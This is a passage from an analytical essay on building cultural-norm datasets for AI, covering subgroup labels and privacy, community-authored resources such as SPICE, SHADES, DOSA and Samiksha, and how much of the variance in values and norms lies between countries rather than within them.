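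Recording distributions partly addresses the objection. If 44% of hosts over 60 would mind an empty plate, nobody can honestly report that older Egyptians expect guests to leave food. This protection requires software to keep the percentage. If a developer turns every share above 50% into a rule, the result will be 108 stereotypes instead of the previous one.

Leaving subgroups out also favours some of them. Madhusudan and colleagues asked eight models questions about India and offered answers from different regions as options, without naming the regions. All eight chose answers from Central and North India more often than expected by chance. The researchers suggest that the dominance of Hindi online and of Hindi-language film partly explains this. An answer presented as "Indian" can therefore be specific to certain regions, and a regional label at least makes that visible.

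Builders can also require each label to improve predictions. Suppose 60% of people in a country follow a custom, with shares of 58%, 59%, 61% and 62% in four regions of equal size. Guessing that a person follows the custom is right 60% of the time, and knowing the person's region doesn't improve the guess. If the regional shares are 20%, 40%, 80% and 100%, the national guess is still right 60% of the time, but a guess based on the regional majority is right 80% of the time. The record of the norm should therefore include region only in the second case. Minkov, Sokolov and colleagues demanded this kind of proof that Russian regions really differ, and the test applies their demand to one norm at a time.

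Even a label that predicts well may not identify a group that shares a norm. "Poor Christian women under 30 in the east" is a statistical category, and its members may have no idea what the others expect. The reference group for a norm might instead be a congregation, or a street where rich and poor of all ages watch one another, and these groups include people from several such categories. Subgroup data can show where practices differ, but finding out whose disapproval sustains them requires asking people whose opinion they care about.

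Errors about small groups may also be harder to correct. More than 100 million Egyptians could object to a false claim about Egyptians, but one about a village sect may never reach anyone who knows better. This is a good reason to require stronger evidence for a subgroup record than for a national one, although the evidence will usually be weaker because the cells are sparse.

### Knowing a person's subgroup

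A chatbot can use subgroup norms only if it has information about which subgroup is relevant. A guest who wants advice on table manners would have to tell a company the host's age, religion and region, which the host has not agreed to. The company could guess instead, since a surname can suggest religion or caste, but it would be guessing about sensitive matters without anyone's knowledge. European Union law gives special protection to data about religious belief and ethnic origin.

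SPLITS! shows how little information such guesses need. Caplan and colleagues sorted users by religion from their posting habits alone. They removed usernames from the public version and prohibit using the data to score or judge individuals. But these precautions don't stop a company from applying the same method to its own customers.

Survey respondents also face a privacy risk, because some of the 108 cells would contain a single person, and a neighbour who knew that person had taken part could read their answer from the table. Statistical offices often withhold very small cells for this reason. Publishing model estimates instead reduces the risk, because a figure of 67% for a cell does not reveal what any one member said.

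A chatbot giving advice can avoid asking for most of this information. It can tell the guest that some Egyptian hosts like guests to leave a little food, that older hosts are more likely to care, and that many don't mind either way. The guest, who knows the host, can decide which description fits without telling the company anything more.

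## Norms written and governed by the communities they describe

Dividing Egypt by region, religion and generation gives Egyptians no say in what the records contain. A researcher in Sydney could write a separate rule about the plate for every province without asking a single host. Supporters of community-authored norms consider this the more serious fault. In their view, a sentence that strangers wrote about one village can be more objectionable than a sentence about all Egyptians that Egyptians wrote and can change.

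In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*, Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) imagine a Romanian boy who asks an AI system for male role models. The system suggests the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu because of his lasting effect on the country. They think such answers come from seeing a culture as an outsider does, and they recommend working closely with people who know it from the inside.

### Four degrees of involvement

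"Community involvement" can mean anything from being paid to tick boxes to owning the data. The table shows what an Egyptian host could do about the record on empty plates at each of four levels of involvement.

| Degree | What the host can do |
|---|---|
| Paid annotation | Answer the builder's question about whether the statement is right |
| Review | Object to the statement, though the builder decides what to do about it |
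| Authorship | Choose what to describe and write the record |
| Control over later use | Decide who may use the record and for what, and withdraw it |

A project can offer community members a lot at one degree of involvement and nothing at the next. Karya, an Indian organisation that gives digital work to people on low incomes, pays well above the Indian minimum wage. TIME reported that it had paid some 30,000 rural Indians a total of 65 million rupees, nearly $800,000. But being paid well doesn't give workers the power to change the questions. The Cultural Atlas lets community members review its content but not write it. IndoCulture's provincial writers wrote items themselves, but the researchers decided which ones to discard.

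### Students list the stereotypes they know

In earlier stereotype collections for India, like SeeGULL, annotators saw a group and a trait and judged only whether the pair was a stereotype. Dev, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people to supply the pairs in *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement*. Local coordinators in four parts of India sent a survey to students at public universities, which reserve places for disadvantaged castes. Each student listed 5 to 15 stereotypes and received 1,000 rupees. The 655 valid responses produced SPICE, a dataset of more than 2,000 stereotypes that covers about 500 groups missing from the earlier collections.

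Dev and colleagues kept every stereotype that students submitted, so nobody had to settle disputes. They also recorded how many students submitted each one, broken down by region, gender, religion and caste. For example, 24 students described Gujaratis as business people, and all 24 were in western India. A single label would lose this information. But the counts don't measure agreement, since a student who didn't mention Gujaratis may just not have thought of them.

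Dev and colleagues tested four language models for bias by checking how often they treated a statement about, say, a Punjabi person as implying something about a loud person. The models did so for 6% to 9% of sentence pairs when the test used only the earlier regional stereotypes, and for 11% to 16% when it also included stereotypes from the students' answers. The models are old, but the result shows that researchers' own lists had missed stereotypes the models had learned.

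Some students from the Scheduled Castes, the official category for castes once treated as untouchable, listed "uneducated" and "untouchable" as stereotypes of Dalits, another name for the same castes. They were reporting what people say about them, not describing themselves. If a developer kept the caste counts and the pairs of groups and stereotypes but lost the survey question, Dalits would appear to endorse the insults.

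### A guessing game for things people take for granted

DOSA began with a survey in which Karya's workers in 18 Indian states named objects and customs important to their state. Seth and colleagues then recruited six new people per state and paired them for a game similar to Taboo. One player gave up to five clues about an item without using synonyms for it, and the other had two guesses. Players were to choose clues that most people from their state would recognise and that set the item apart.

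The game tested whether a description made sense to someone else from the same state. An outsider's phrase such as "crepe-like" for a dosa would be a poor clue for a player from Tamil Nadu. Three people described each item and the guesser rated the clues, but there was no procedure for settling a disagreement about what an item meant.

After the game, the researchers asked both players what was missing from the list. The survey had produced 267 items, many of which players considered well known all over India, and these conversations added another 348. One player said the game reminded them of things they "do not necessarily think about" as different. This method seems to recover some of the unremarked habits that mined data tends to miss. The language models that Seth and colleagues tested also identified far fewer of the added items, which is consistent with mined data missing them. However,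 the added items had not gone through the game, so their descriptions may just have been less helpful.

### Contributors who set the rules

*SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025) gave contributors more influence over the design. It grew out of an international effort to build an open multilingual language model. Twenty participants, speakers of eight languages, began planning a collection of stereotypes and then invited others to join. The final group had 43 native or fluent speakers of 16 languages, at least two per language, all credited as authors.

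Contributors wrote down stereotypes they knew from places where they had lived, then translated them into English and from there into the other languages. Each contributor marked whether a stereotype was familiar in their own regions. "Kids are pure at heart", first written in Hindi, was familiar in more than 30 regions. Listing it only under India would have wrongly suggested that the idea was specifically Indian.

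The group discussed disagreements until it reached a consensus on which kinds of stereotype to include and how to translate difficult phrases. The researchers had considered generating test sentences from templates, in which software swaps one group's name for another. But swapping "women" for "men" in the French sentence "Les femmes sont gentilles" also requires changing the adjective. The discussions therefore led the speakers to write the contrasting sentences by hand, and those with training in linguistics built the templates afterwards.

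Most contributors were researchers at universities and technology companies. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an international collaboration is not the same as development by a local community, and that minorities within a region may know different stereotypes. The regions are also mostly countries, which shows that contributors can have a real say over a dataset and still organise it by nation.

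### Community-led evaluation in India

Karya, Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public involvement in AI governance, developed a process called Samiksha for testing chatbots. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot on health advice. They interviewed representatives of five civil-society organisations, four of which already had chatbots. Fifteen paid workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then wrote 810 questions they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist.

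Some of these questions describe norms unusually well, although they aren't norm records. One person writes that the older women at home say a newborn should be breastfed immediately, but hospital doctors prevent it, and asks what to do. Another has had a caesarean and reports that everybody says it's time for a second child. Without making a claim about what Indians do, both questions identify whose expectations matter, which Bicchieri's account of norms requires and most datasets omit.

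The organisations disagreed about what makes a good answer. One favoured reassurance, even if slightly misleading, and directions to a nearby clinic. Another wanted complete and accurate answers with references. Hamna and colleagues valued hearing both views, but they decided what to keep, reducing everyone's advice to four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy, and completeness without wordiness. None of these covers reassurance, or the family circumstances that one organisation wanted chatbots to take into account.

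Hamna and colleagues' sample questions also influenced what the workers wrote. After reading one about snake bites, several workers wrote about rat bites. Another sample asked why pregnant women shouldn't eat mango or jackfruit, and a worker wrote a similar question about papaya. A developer who counted such questions to learn what worries Indians would partly be counting the researchers' suggestions. The researchers plan to give broader examples in future.

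The project has since grown to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 human evaluations, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, published a month before the February 2026 summit. Karya reports "over 20,000" questions. Community evaluators now compare answers from several models, and domain experts and partner organisations check a sample of their judgements. In one example, a woman writes in a mix of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her and she wants to be safe without sending him to jail. A model replies in English with a section of the law. Answers based on local advice suggest a confidential helpline, or a protection order that wouldn't put him in prison.

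The Collective Intelligence Project states that the checks confirmed the evaluators' judgement and that locally grounded evaluation produces better outcomes. It gives no agreement rate for the first claim and no comparison for the second. The example is persuasive, but a developer could also have got those answers from a few Indian lawyers and counsellors.

### Recording disagreement with Wikibench

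SPICE kept everyone's answers without discussion, while SHADES recorded the consensus reached through discussion. Wikibench, which Tzu-Sheng Kuo and colleagues presented in 2024, combines the two approaches. It lets Wikipedia editors build a dataset for testing the AI tools that flag harmful edits to articles.

An editor who comes across an edit can label it as damaging or not, state whether it was made in good faith, and mark the judgement as uncertain. The edit then gets its own page, which lists each person's label and a "primary" label for the community's current view. Anyone can change the primary label and explain why on a discussion page, much as they would revise an article. The individual labels remain visible, so a developer can distinguish an edit that all the editors considered damaging from one they disagreed about. In a field study on Wikipedia, editors also used the system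 to refine the definitions of the labels and to debate which edits belonged in the dataset.

Egyptian participants could each rate an empty plate as fine, rude or dependent on the occasion, then argue about the primary label. If someone pointed out that an empty plate matters only at formal dinners, the group could split the record in two. Future users would see both the result and the objections.

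But Wikipedia's editors already have rules for arguing and years of practice, which a panel of strangers would lack. The panel's most persistent members could win by tiring out the rest. Public labels might also discourage a young woman from contradicting her elders about marriage. Anonymous labels would protect her, but they would make it harder to detect one person voting ten times.

The opinion article *Confusing the Map for the Territory* supports this kind of deliberation for contested concepts, and argues that a single correct label will always work against cultural diversity. It adds that the result depends on who takes part and who pays for it.

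### Control after publication

Authors can lose all influence once a dataset is public. Indigenous groups have thought about this problem the longest, because researchers have often taken their knowledge, published it and given little back. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published the CARE principles:

- *Collective benefit* means that Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
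- *Authority to control* means that they have the right to govern it.
- *Responsibility* requires people who work with the data to show how they use it to the community's benefit.
- *Ethics* puts the community's rights and wellbeing first at every stage, including future uses.

The CARE principles complement an earlier set, FAIR, for making data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. An open dataset of a community's mourning customs would fully meet the FAIR principles, but CARE would also require its publisher to show that the community agreed to its open publication and can restrict access.

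Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, put similar ideas into a licence. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of te reo Māori, the Māori language, within ten days for its campaign. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition software. The licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, so Te Hiku acts as the recordings' caretaker rather than their owner. Anyone who wants access must respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers consented to, and pass any benefits back to Māori.

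SHADES has a weaker form of control. Users must agree not to train models on it, and Mitchell and colleagues apply stricter access rules to languages with fewer resources, such as Marathi and Bengali. They mention kaitiakitanga as an example of the extra protection some languages may need. But the project's organisers, rather than bodies that represent Marathi or Bengali speakers, grant access.

A licence also covers only the material it is attached to. OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper, released in 2022, on audio from the web that included more than a thousand hours of te reo Māori, and people at Te Hiku objected. Norms are even harder to protect than recordings, because copyright covers the wording of a sentence about a funeral custom but generally not the fact it states. Anyone who reads the sentence can restate that fact in other words. A community can reliably keep a norm private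 only by not publishing it.

### Who speaks for the community

Critics of this approach worry, with good reason, that a community's most powerful or best-educated members will speak for all of it. DOSA's survey required 12 years of schooling and fluent English. In SPICE, 92.5% of respondents were aged 18 to 24, 6% identified as Scheduled Castes and 4% as Scheduled Tribes. These groups made up about 17% and 9% of India's population in the 2011 census, so both were underrepresented even though the sample came from universities with reserved places. *PARIKSHA*, an earlier evaluation of models in Indian languages that collected 90,000 human judgements, describes its workers as representing "the average Indian", although there is no average Indian to consult about caste or marriage.

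Seth and colleagues ask "whom to consult?" after noticing that some participants gave much richer answers than others. Several organisations in the Samiksha pilot told Hamna and colleagues that they couldn't speak for users and could only report what had worked for them. Still, an organisation's view of a community can favour one side within it. One representative said that if a woman's family opposed her taking a training course, a chatbot shouldn't just tell her to ignore them. This may be wise in her situation, or it may give the family's wishes more weight than she would.

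The invented Romanian boy raises the same difficulty. Many Romanians tell pollsters they remember Ceaușescu as a good leader, so asking insiders wouldn't necessarily remove him from the answer. Mihalcea and colleagues present one side of a disagreement among Romanians as the insider's view.

A partial remedy is to record who said what, as Dev and colleagues did, and to recruit the people a norm constrains as well as those who enforce it. For rules about brides, that means asking brides without their mothers-in-law present. These steps make elite domination visible and may reduce it. Outsiders also have to choose whom to consult, and most of their datasets include even less information about their informants.

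### Insiders who essentialise

Abu-Lughod's example of Gandhian appeals to Hindu spirituality showed that people make sweeping claims about their own culture too. More recently, Mihalcea and colleagues, whose team has ties to India and 11 other countries, generalise about India as a whole in a paper on making AI more inclusive. They imagine a developer who brings a teaching tool to Indian villages, where it fails because it rewards individual achievement in "India's collectivist society".

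Communities sometimes oversimplify their own identity deliberately. In 1985, the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak described a "strategic use" of essentialism for an openly stated political purpose. For example, a minority seeking schools in its own language may present itself as one people with one tradition to help its members act together, although they know how much they differ. Spivak later distanced herself from the phrase because people used it to excuse ordinary essentialism.

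A political claim such as "we all marry within the community" is easier to misread in a dataset than at a rally, where listeners know who is speaking and what the speaker wants. In a norm record, it looks like a neutral description, and a chatbot may repeat it to a teenager whose parents accuse her of betraying tradition. Builders could add a field for the purpose of each statement, so that a line from a campaign leaflet isn't treated like a survey result. Supporters of community control could reply that a group is entitled to decide how others describe it. That is a strong reason to let the group withhold information or object to an insult, but a weaker reason to let its leaders tell outsiders that it has no dissenters.

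### Drawing the boundary first

Before anyone can consult a community, someone must decide who belongs to it, which brings back the problem that community authorship was supposed to avoid. Seth and colleagues let people choose the state that best represented their cultural identity, but the researchers had already decided that the choices would be states. *Confusing the Map for the Territory* warns against equating an identity category with lived experience. For example, someone with an Egyptian passport may have no experience of hosting a formal dinner.

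Control requires an even clearer community boundary than authorship does, because somebody has to grant or refuse permission. Māori tribes have recognised institutions, and Te Hiku is accountable to tribes in its region. Nobody has comparable authority over the table manners of more than 100 million Egyptians. The Egyptian government might be an exception, but its control would hardly be better than relying on an Australian guidebook. The CARE principles therefore fit most country-level norms poorly. They fit best where a community already governs itself and has a history of outsiders taking its knowledge.

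Builders can choose authors separately for each norm, based on that norm's reference group. For a norm about hosting dinner, they could start with people who have hosted dinners, then recruit authors from the groups those hosts name. This takes longer than choosing authors by country.

### Cost and coverage

The payments can be small. At 10 rupees each, Samiksha's 810 original questions cost 8,100 rupees, or about $100. SPICE's 655 valid responses cost 655,000 rupees, or roughly $8,000 (about $4 per stereotype). The larger expense is usually staff time. Karya's coordinators trained the workers, reviewed their questions and gave individual feedback, which Hamna and colleagues expect to be difficult at a larger scale. The five organisations received no payment for their interviews, though the researchers plan to pay them in future.

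Coverage depends on where researchers have contacts. SPICE has no survey site in India's northeast, yet students elsewhere submitted "Chinese" as a stereotype of northeasterners. SHADES includes no region in sub-Saharan Africa except Sudan and Mauritania, which only some definitions count as sub-Saharan. Web mining covers more places at once, but also unevenly. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, Brazil, Uganda and Sri Lanka have shown interest in the Samiksha process, and Sri Lanka has completed a small version.

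### Whether community authorship reduces stereotyping

The most direct evidence comes from research on images. Hamna and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Melissa Hall and co-workers, which found that annotators living outside a region were more likely to accept exaggerated or stereotypical pictures of it as representative. This supports using local people as judges, but it doesn't show that they write less stereotyped sentences.

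In the Samiksha pilot, local evaluators' ratings of the chatbots' answers correlated only weakly with those of two language models (about 0.13), while the models' ratings correlated moderately with each other (about 0.40). The local evaluators gave lower scores than the models and noticed more missing information. But Hamna and colleagues do not report how well the local evaluators agreed among themselves. If they disagreed a lot, that alone could explain much of the weak correlation. The ratings also concerned the quality of health advice, not stereotypes.

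SPICE and SHADES can't answer the question because their contributors were asked for stereotypes. DOSA's added items suggest that conversation between insiders uncovers less familiar material, but Seth and colleagues didn't have outsiders play the same game. None of these projects compares norm records by insiders and outsiders on the same topics.

Researchers could run such a comparison fairly easily by asking people living in Egypt, Egyptian emigrants and foreigners who know the country to write records about the same 20 situations, using the same form and for the same pay. A separate panel of Egyptians could rate the records without knowing who wrote them, and a survey of hosts could check the records' accuracy. Having the Egyptian writers discuss their drafts in one condition would show whether deliberation helps or mainly makes the most confident writer's version look like everyone's.

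## How much norms differ between countries and within them

Egyptians who write their own norm records may still disagree about the empty-plate norm. The more they disagree, and the more their answers resemble those of Libyans or Greeks, the less the label "Egypt" adds to a record. Researchers usually express this as the share of variance in answers that lies between countries, a figure that is easy to misread.

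### Splitting the variance

Variance measures how widely answers spread around their average. Anyone with survey data from several countries can split it into two parts:

total variance = between-country variance + within-country variance

Between-country variance measures how far national averages spread around the overall average, and within-country variance measures how far individuals spread around their own country's average. Dividing the between-country variance by the total variance gives the share that lies between countries.

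Suppose 70% of people in one country accept phone calls on trains, and 50% do in another country of equal size. The variance of answers to a yes-or-no question is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Variance within the first country | 0.7 × 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Variance within the second country | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
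| Average within-country variance | (0.21 + 0.25)/2 | 0.23 |
| Between-country variance | (0.1² + 0.1²)/2 | 0.01 |
| Country's share | 0.01/0.24 | 4.2% |

If 70% of passengers accept calls in one country and 50% do in another, the gap is 20 points, yet country accounts for only about 4% of the variance. Knowing a passenger's country also does not improve the best single guess about whether she accepts calls. Without that information, the best guess is that she does, which is right 60% of the time. The same guess is right 70% of the time in the first country and 50% in the second, which still averages 60%.

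But the gap is very useful for predicting how a crowd will react. In a carriage of 40 passengers, about 12 would mind a call in the first country and 20 in the second. If the passengers are a random sample, the chance that at least half of them mind is under 1% in the first country and about 56% in the second. Even with one other passenger, the risk of annoying her is 50% in the second country compared with 30% in the first, which might persuade a considerate traveller to delay the call.

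The share alone doesn't show whether knowing someone's country improves guesses about them. In the next table, two countries of equal size fall on opposite sides of 50%, so the best guess about a person depends on their country.

| Country's share of variance | People who accept calls | Correct guesses, country unknown | Correct guesses, country known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% and 45% | 50% | 55% |
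| 4% | 60% and 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 20% | 72% and 28% | 50% | 72% |
| 50% | 85% and 15% | 50% | 85% |

Here, a share of 20% means that most people in one country accept something that most people in the other reject, even though 20% sounds small. With a share of 4%, guesses improve by 10 points here but not at all in the first example.

The share of variation that lies between countries also depends on which countries researchers compare and how carefully respondents answer. Comparing Sweden with Norway will usually produce a smaller share than comparing Sweden with Ethiopia. Careless answers also reduce the share, because they add variation within every country. If a fifth of respondents ticked boxes at random, a true share of 20% would appear as about 13%.

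### The ecological fallacy

It is an ecological fallacy to conclude from the 70% figure that the passenger opposite accepts phone calls. The error can be worse when it concerns a relationship between two traits, as the sociologist William Robinson showed in 1950 with figures from the 1930 United States census. States with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53), but foreign-born individuals were slightly more likely to be illiterate (0.12). Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Similarly, even if more urban countries are more tolerant of phone calls, city dwellers may not be more tolerant than villagers.

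*Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) distinguishes this standard version of the fallacy from a more extreme one, which it describes as common in research on national culture. The extreme version treats national culture as the cause of what individuals do, which rules out other influences and their own choices. For example, an observer makes this mistake by attributing an Egyptian guest's leftover rice to Egyptian culture when the guest was just full.

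A difference between countries can be real and important even when the opinions of their people overlap. The two train carriages would react quite differently, although most of the variation in opinion lies within each country.

### What surveys of values find

Most of the large studies measure values, or what people consider important in life, rather than norms. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analysed three datasets, each using a different measure of values. One covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries. The other two were representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries worldwide.

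Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and they think this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence. The researchers also ruled out the reference-group effect as an explanation. This effect can hide real differences between countries because people rate themselves against their compatriots instead of a common standard.

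Only conformity values had the pattern that Fischer and Schwartz would expect if members of a country shared a culture. In Schwartz's theory, these values concern holding back from actions that would upset others or break social expectations, so they are the closest of his values to social norms. But people in two countries can care equally about obeying the rules and still have different rules, for example about phone calls.

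In "A New Way to Look at the Data" (2019), Paul Hanel and colleagues measured similarity as the percentage of answers that two groups have in common. In the train example, at least 50% of people in each country accept calls and at least 30% mind them, so the overlap is 80%. They grouped 86,272 people by country, age, gender, education, income and religion, and compared the groups on 22 variables, including values, moral attitudes and trust. The average overlap between two groups was above 90%. In further experiments, readers who saw the overlap judged the groups more accurately than readers who saw an ordinary chart of differences.

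"Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology" (Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses the variance share as a measure of distance between countries. It applies the fixation index, a statistic from population genetics, to the World Values Survey by treating each question as a gene and each possible answer as a variant of that gene. The result is 0 if two countries have the same mix of answers, and 1 if everyone within each country gives the same answer but the two countries' answers differ. For the question about train calls alone, it would be 0.042, the same 4% as before.

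The survey covers values, beliefs and some behaviour, but not what people expect of one another at dinner. Muthukrishna and colleagues also compared regions within large countries and found the United States relatively homogeneous. A national label may therefore lose less information there than in India, where Madhusudan and colleagues found much regional disagreement about customs.

### Averages of people and averages of samples

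*Does Country Equate with Culture?* analyzed 558 studies of Hofstede's value dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power, and found that about 80% of variation lies within countries. Each data point is the average of a whole sample, such as a group of students or managers, so the figure does not describe variation between individuals, although critics of country labels often quote it as if it did.

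Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Suppose researchers drew many random samples of 100 people from the two countries in the train example. The sample averages would vary by chance, but only by a few points, so country would account for about 81% of the variance between them, compared with 4% of the variance between individuals. A country share of only about 20% between sample averages suggests that samples from the same country differ by much more than chance would produce. For example, a survey of students in the 1980s may have little in common with a survey of factory workers in the same country in the 2000s.

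The corresponding figures for individual answers are much lower. According to *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Hofstede acknowledged that country accounted for 4.2% of the variance in answers to his survey, and a later reanalysis of his data put the share at 1% to 7%, depending on the question. Some of the remaining variance is noise, because a single answer is a poor measure of a person's values.

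The analysis could also understate how much country matters. For lack of data, it merges Arab countries into one region and African countries other than South Africa into another, so any difference between Egypt and Morocco counts as variation inside a "country". The samples are also not representative of their populations, so differences between two samples from one country can reflect who took part more than how people there differ.

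*Does Country Equate with Culture?* suggests that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions, social classes, and free or oppressed societies. Profession and class vary within a country, but everyone in a country gets the same political freedom score at a given time. Grouping people by their country's freedom score can therefore explain more variance than grouping them by country only if some countries' scores change over the years of the surveys.

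### Why regions still sort themselves by country

Minkov and Hofstede's finding that regions tend to cluster by country is more favourable to national labels. *National Culture and Africa Revisited* (van Pinxteren, 2019) reports that they used 299 regions in 28 countries and chose 26 questions about values by trial and error. Of the 64 African regions, 58 clustered with the rest of their country.

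This result can hold even if country explains very little of the variation between individuals. Suppose 69%, 70% and 71% of people in three regions of the first country accept phone calls on trains, compared with 49%, 50% and 51% in three regions of the second. It would be easy to sort the regions by country using these rates, but country would account for only about 4% of the variance between people.

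Regional averages can hide differences between occupations as well as language groups, because each region contains students, managers and farmers. Van Pinxteren adds that the regions are not comparable units, since Minkov and Hofstede divided Rwanda, a small country, into 12 regions and Ethiopia, a large and diverse one, into five.

He therefore repeated the analysis with ethnolinguistic groups, using a survey of 35 African countries from 2014 and 2015. In the 26 countries south of the Sahara with data on more than one group, 126 of 187 groups (67%) clustered with others from their country, compared with 91% for Minkov and Hofstede's regions. The results varied widely between countries. All 12 of Liberia's groups fell into one cluster, while Uganda's 14 groups were spread over nine clusters.

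The change from regions to ethnic groups accounts for only part of the lower figure, because van Pinxteren also covered more countries and used different questions. In the five countries in both studies, the figures were 63% for ethnic groups and 87% for regions. His survey was mainly about democracy and government, and he selected 32 questions that correlated with existing measures of culture. Still, the African results are a good reason to test a national label separately in each country.

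### Why both sides cite the same figures

Critics and defenders of country labels can describe the train example with different figures, all of them correct. A critic can say that country explains 4% of the variance and that the two populations overlap by 80%. A defender can say that the gap is 20 points. The defender can also say that in random samples of 100 people from each country, the sample from the more accepting country would, about 99.8% of the time, contain more people who accept calls.

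A standard formula shows how a small share can go together with a dependable national average. If s is the country's share of the variance and k is the number of respondents in each country, then

reliability of the national averages = ks/(1 + (k − 1)s)

Reliability ranges from 0, when differences between the averages are due entirely to chance, to 1, when they are not due to chance at all. With a share of 4.2% and 1,000 respondents per country, reliability is about 0.98.

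In "Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures" (2011), Michele Gelfand and colleagues measured something closer to norms than most of these surveys do. They asked 6,823 people in 33 nations how strict their country's norms are and how strongly people react when someone breaks them. Country accounted for about 13% of the variance in answers, while the reliability of the national averages was 0.97. A critic of country-level statements can cite the 13% to argue that compatriots see their own society differently, while a defender can cite the 0.97 as evidence that some nations really are stricter. However, people asked about "this country" may repeat its reputation, and a measure of general strictness doesn't show whether any particular rule exists.

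The right figure depends on how the country label is used. A rail company deciding where to put up signs about phone calls needs national averages. For a chatbot advising a guest about one host, the relevant figure is how much knowing the host's country improves a guess about that host, which may be very little.

The share of variance that country explains also differs from norm to norm. Country accounts for almost all the variance in which side of the road people drive on, since nearly everyone in Britain drives on the left and nearly everyone in France drives on the right. The share is probably much smaller for many everyday manners, since the Global Study of Everyday Norms found wide agreement across societies about what suits each situation. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* limits its conclusions to values and allows that country may be the best available label for customs or language.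 Builders would need to calculate the share separately for each norm.

### People judging their own country

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) offers more direct evidence about norms by studying conflicts between a local norm and a personal preference. In one item, somebody at a family dinner in Ukraine can follow the local norm by finishing the meal and complimenting the host, or follow a personal preference by leaving a little food to signal satisfaction. The norms come from NormAd and a collection based on Wikipedia, while the language model GPT-4o generated the preferences.

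For their human study, Borah and colleagues recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and collected 4,098 judgements of 63 NormAd scenarios. Participants said what they would do themselves and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The scenarios were set in the participant's own country, a nearby country or a distant one.

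People agreed least about scenarios from their own country. Borah and colleagues measured agreement as the share who chose the more popular option, so a split of 70 to 30 counts as 70% agreement. They interpret this as evidence of disagreement within countries and connect it to earlier research in which people saw more variety in their own group than in others.

Another possible explanation is that some of the disagreement is about whether the norm in the record exists. Participants read in the survey's instructions that one option followed the local expectation and the other followed the actor's preference. A Brazilian who knows nothing about Ukrainian dinners has little reason to doubt this, but a Brazilian reading about Brazil can compare the supposed norm with experience. Such disagreement would count against NormAd and be a reason to ask local people before using its records as answer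 keys.

The number of participants judging each scenario could also affect the comparison. If three people each toss a coin, the more common result accounts for 75% of the tosses on average. With 20 people, the figure is about 59%. If fewer participants judged each foreign scenario than each domestic one, agreement about foreign countries would look higher for this reason alone.

The participant's country also made some difference. The table gives the percentage who chose the personal preference over the norm.

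| Participant's country | Would do so themselves | Consider it socially appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% |

If the five groups were of equal size, the participant's country would account for about 3% of the variance in each column. Most people in every country chose the norm on both questions, so knowing where a participant lived would not change the best guess of their answer. The pattern also doesn't fit the usual division into individualist and collectivist nations. Americans chose the personal preference for themselves less often than they considered it appropriate, while Brazilians chose it for themselves more often than they considered it appropriate.

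Borah and colleagues then tested which factors best predicted the answers by removing one at a time from a statistical model and measuring how much worse the model fitted. Removing the scenario's country worsened the fit by 67.4 points for people's own choices and 53.5 for their judgements of what is appropriate. Removing the participant's country worsened it by 18.5 and 22.9 points, respectively. Age and gender had no significant effect.

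This ranking supports paying attention to country, but less strongly than it may appear. Each country had its own scenarios, so a country's apparent effect may partly reflect the topics of its scenarios. People chose the norm more often in scenarios about food, greetings and work than in those about gifts or privacy, so a country with more food scenarios would appear to have more compelling norms.

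The result for age and gender is also uncertain, because removing them changed the fit by exactly 0.00. Removing even an irrelevant factor normally changes the fit slightly, so other terms in the model may already have contained the same information. Borah and colleagues did not test class, religion or caste, so the study can't show whether country matters more than those divisions.

Borah and colleagues gave language models 318,720 items that repeat the same scenarios with people of different countries, ages and genders. Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. The models more often chose a personal preference over the norm in Western and Latin American settings than in most Asian and Middle Eastern ones. The researchers warn that this pattern may reflect stereotypes or training data and should not be taken as a fact about those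 countries.

The answers depended more on the model than on the country. In one part of the test, the strength of association was 0.354 for the model and 0.121 for the country, or about 12.5% and 1.5% of the variance when squared. But the rate at which models allowed the preference ranged from 2.7% for one country to 35.2% for another, so models can treat particular countries very differently even when country accounts for only about 1.5% of the variance.

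Models often picked the most common human answer, but their answers were a poor guide to when people disagreed. Borah and colleagues prompted them to answer as people of various countries, ages and genders, and checked whether their answers varied more on the scenarios that divided the human participants. The highest correlation between model and human variation, for GPT-5.4-mini, was only 0.24. Assigning these identities did not consistently bring the models' answers closer to people's.

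### Are beliefs about nations accurate?

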